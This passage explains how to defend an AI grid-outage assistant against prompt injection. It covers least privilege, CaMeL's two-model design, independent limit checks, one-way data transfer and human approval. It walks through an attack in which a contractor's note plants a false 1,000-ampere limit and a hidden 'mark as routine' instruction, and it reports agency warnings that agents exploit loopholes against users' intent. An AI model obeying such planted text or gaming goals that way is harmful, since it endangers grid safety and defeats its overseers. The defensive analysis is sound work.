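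Least privilege limits access by giving a person or program only the permissions needed for the current task. When the outage assistant assesses a request for line 8, it needs to read that request, the current procedures and the relevant part of the network model. It does not need relay passwords, access to the staff email system or permission to change a procedure. A jailbreak or planted instruction cannot give the assistant a permission that the surrounding software withholds.

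The assistant should receive permissions for each task rather than hold them all the time. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the danger of a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using someone else's authority. If the assistant always has the combined permissions of every reviewer, an attacker could exploit all of them with one malicious note.

Least privilege leaves a risk inside the permitted task. An assistant that must be able to file recommendations can still file a bad one.

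### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design for agents that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions exactly as written. In the outage assistant, it could work like this:

1. A reviewer asks for an assessment of one request. The planning model sees the reviewer's words but not the contractor's note, and writes a short program. The program fetches the request, finds the line and the dates, looks up the limit, runs a simulation and displays the result.
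2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the note, a second model reads the note and returns the fact. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the utility's rules. One rule might be that an operating limit must come from an approved procedure.

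A command in the note can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the note. The note can still lead the second model to return a false value, such as 1,000 amperes for line 7. The label shows that the number came from an outside company, and the rule stops the program from using it as a limit. CaMeL has no way to check whether a value is true, so it offers no protection if the approved procedure is forged.

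Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Tasks are harder to plan when the next step depends on a document's contents, because the planning model can't read the document first.

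Splitting the work between two models can stop attacks that get past training. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested planted text that tries to make an agent leak a secret. Some of these attacks succeeded despite SecAlign's training. A simple version of CaMeL's two-model split kept the attack success rate at 0% because the model that read the planted text had no access to the secret.

The labels matter when an attacker falsifies data instead of planting a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against such attacks in several settings.

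| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Two models, no tracking of labels | 25.0% |
| Normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Strict tracking | 0% |

Normal tracking barely helped because the software lost the label when the second model extracted a value, so untrusted data passed as trusted. Strict tracking, which also follows indirect influences on a value, stopped every attack. The researchers caution that writing a complete set of rules is much harder in a real organisation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the approach's guarantee covers only the parts of a system where the tracking works, which is rarely the whole system.

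### Fixed limits and one-way data

A separate program can check every command before it takes effect. For the outage assistant, it might accept only a valid equipment number, a start time and an end time, and reject free text. It would then take the limit for line 7 from the approved list, run the power-flow simulation itself and block the outage if the current exceeded 800 amperes. It could also cap the number of recommendations per hour, so a manipulated assistant could not file hundreds before anyone noticed.

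The program must not get the limit from the assistant, or a forged note could change both the recommendation and the check. In two of the simulated infrastructure tests, checks based on independent records or meters stopped every attack that the models had accepted. Such a check covers only what engineers have written into it, so a program that tests only for overloads will approve an outage that leaves a repair crew without safe access.

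The joint guidance from CISA and its partners also aims to keep AI from becoming a route into OT. It favours "push-based" designs, in which the OT network sends out selected data or summaries and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. For data going to the business network, it recommends one-way transfer through an intermediate store that keeps an audit trail. Some operators enforce the one-way transfer with a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction.

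With one-way transfer, a hijacked assistant at level 4 of the Purdue model cannot send a command to a circuit breaker, but it can still leak the exported data or give a person bad advice.

### Human approval and manual operation

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop. They warn that when an AI system directly influences control, a problem can grow before anyone notices. A person can also use information the assistant lacks, such as unexpected damage that a crew has reported by phone.

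Human approval loses much of its value if reviewers come to rely on the assistant. After hundreds of correct recommendations, they have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The same guidance warns that operators may overlook safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills they need when the AI fails.

The workload makes this worse. The Californian grid operator receives about 700 new outage requests a day. Checking each one independently for five minutes would take about 58 hours a day, or more than seven full-time reviewers. If the utility has two, they can easily end up approving requests after reading only the assistant's summary.

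A utility can make approval more useful by showing the simulation result and the approved limit, both taken directly from their sources, next to the recommendation. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors. Supervisors could also add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to a practice queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

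Staff also need a way to work without the assistant. The guidance calls for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and for plans that explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The survey is cited in the OT Cyber Coalition's November report on AI security, as described in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The question concerned manual operation in general, not the loss of an AI assistant, but an assistant that erodes manual skills would probably lower the figure.

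### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether OT needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies tell operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. Because language models can be unreliable and hallucinate, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT environments.

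"Safety" here means preventing physical harm, such as injury or damage to equipment. The advice rules out letting the outage assistant decide whether the grid can safely lose line 8, but not using a model to search procedures or draft a report.

The guidance also advises operators to negotiate with suppliers for the right to switch AI features off, ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the supplier, and require notice if the supplier learns that its AI can give improper advice. It recommends logging the AI system's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell them apart from a person's. The advice is voluntary.

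In May 2026, agencies from several countries issued separate guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The NSA (2026), the US intelligence agency that co-signed the guidance, says it addresses agents in critical infrastructure. The guidance is stricter than the 2025 document, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

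Later advice has been similar. After an incident in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that an agent may find a loophole that technically achieves its goal but defeats the user's intention, and recommended that people review and approve agents' actions. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that US agencies added in October for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with AI agents.

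Read literally, the May guidance would exclude much of what the Californian system already does, because outage requests involve sensitive information and are not low-risk. A utility that still uses such an assistant should at least narrow its task until a wrong answer or action has limited consequences.

### The outage assistant, read-only and acting

The read-only version of the outage assistant searches, summarises and displays a draft, but can't change anything. The acting version also enters recommendations in the outage system.

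| Control | Read-only | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads only what the reviewer may read | Also has one tool, which files a recommendation for one request |
| Contractor's note | Appears on screen as the sender's claim | Goes only to a model without tools |
| Limits | A program flags any quoted limit that differs from the approved list | The program also blocks unsafe recommendations |
| OT data | Arrives through a one-way transfer | Arrives through a one-way transfer |
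| Human role | Decides every request | Decides every request, after seeing the simulation |
| If it fails | Staff search the procedures themselves | Staff disable the filing tool and withdraw pending recommendations |

Suppose a contractor's note claims that line 7 can now carry 1,000 amperes and contains a hidden instruction to mark the outage of line 8 as routine. The simulation shows that line 7 would have to carry 900 amperes.

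In the read-only form, the assistant might repeat the false limit and describe the outage as routine. The program flags that the limit differs from the approved 800 amperes, and the reviewer sees the simulated overload. The attack now succeeds only if the reviewer ignores both warnings.

In the acting form, the attack could put a bad recommendation into the official record, where other staff might trust it. CaMeL's design prevents the note from adding an action, and the label on the 1,000-ampere figure prevents the program from using it as a limit. If either safeguard fails, the simulation still blocks the recommendation.

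The acting assistant should not approve routine outages by itself, because it would then be making a safety decision, and an attacker would try to get an outage labelled "routine". If engineers can define a routine outage precisely, an ordinary program can apply their rule to approved data without a language model; otherwise, a person should decide.

These controls fail together if an insider changes the approved limit to 1,000 amperes. The assistant quotes the new limit correctly, the program finds no difference and the simulation shows no overload. The utility therefore needs a second engineer to approve every change to the limit list. It also needs a protective relay on line 7 that responds to the measured current, with settings that neither the assistant nor the list can change.
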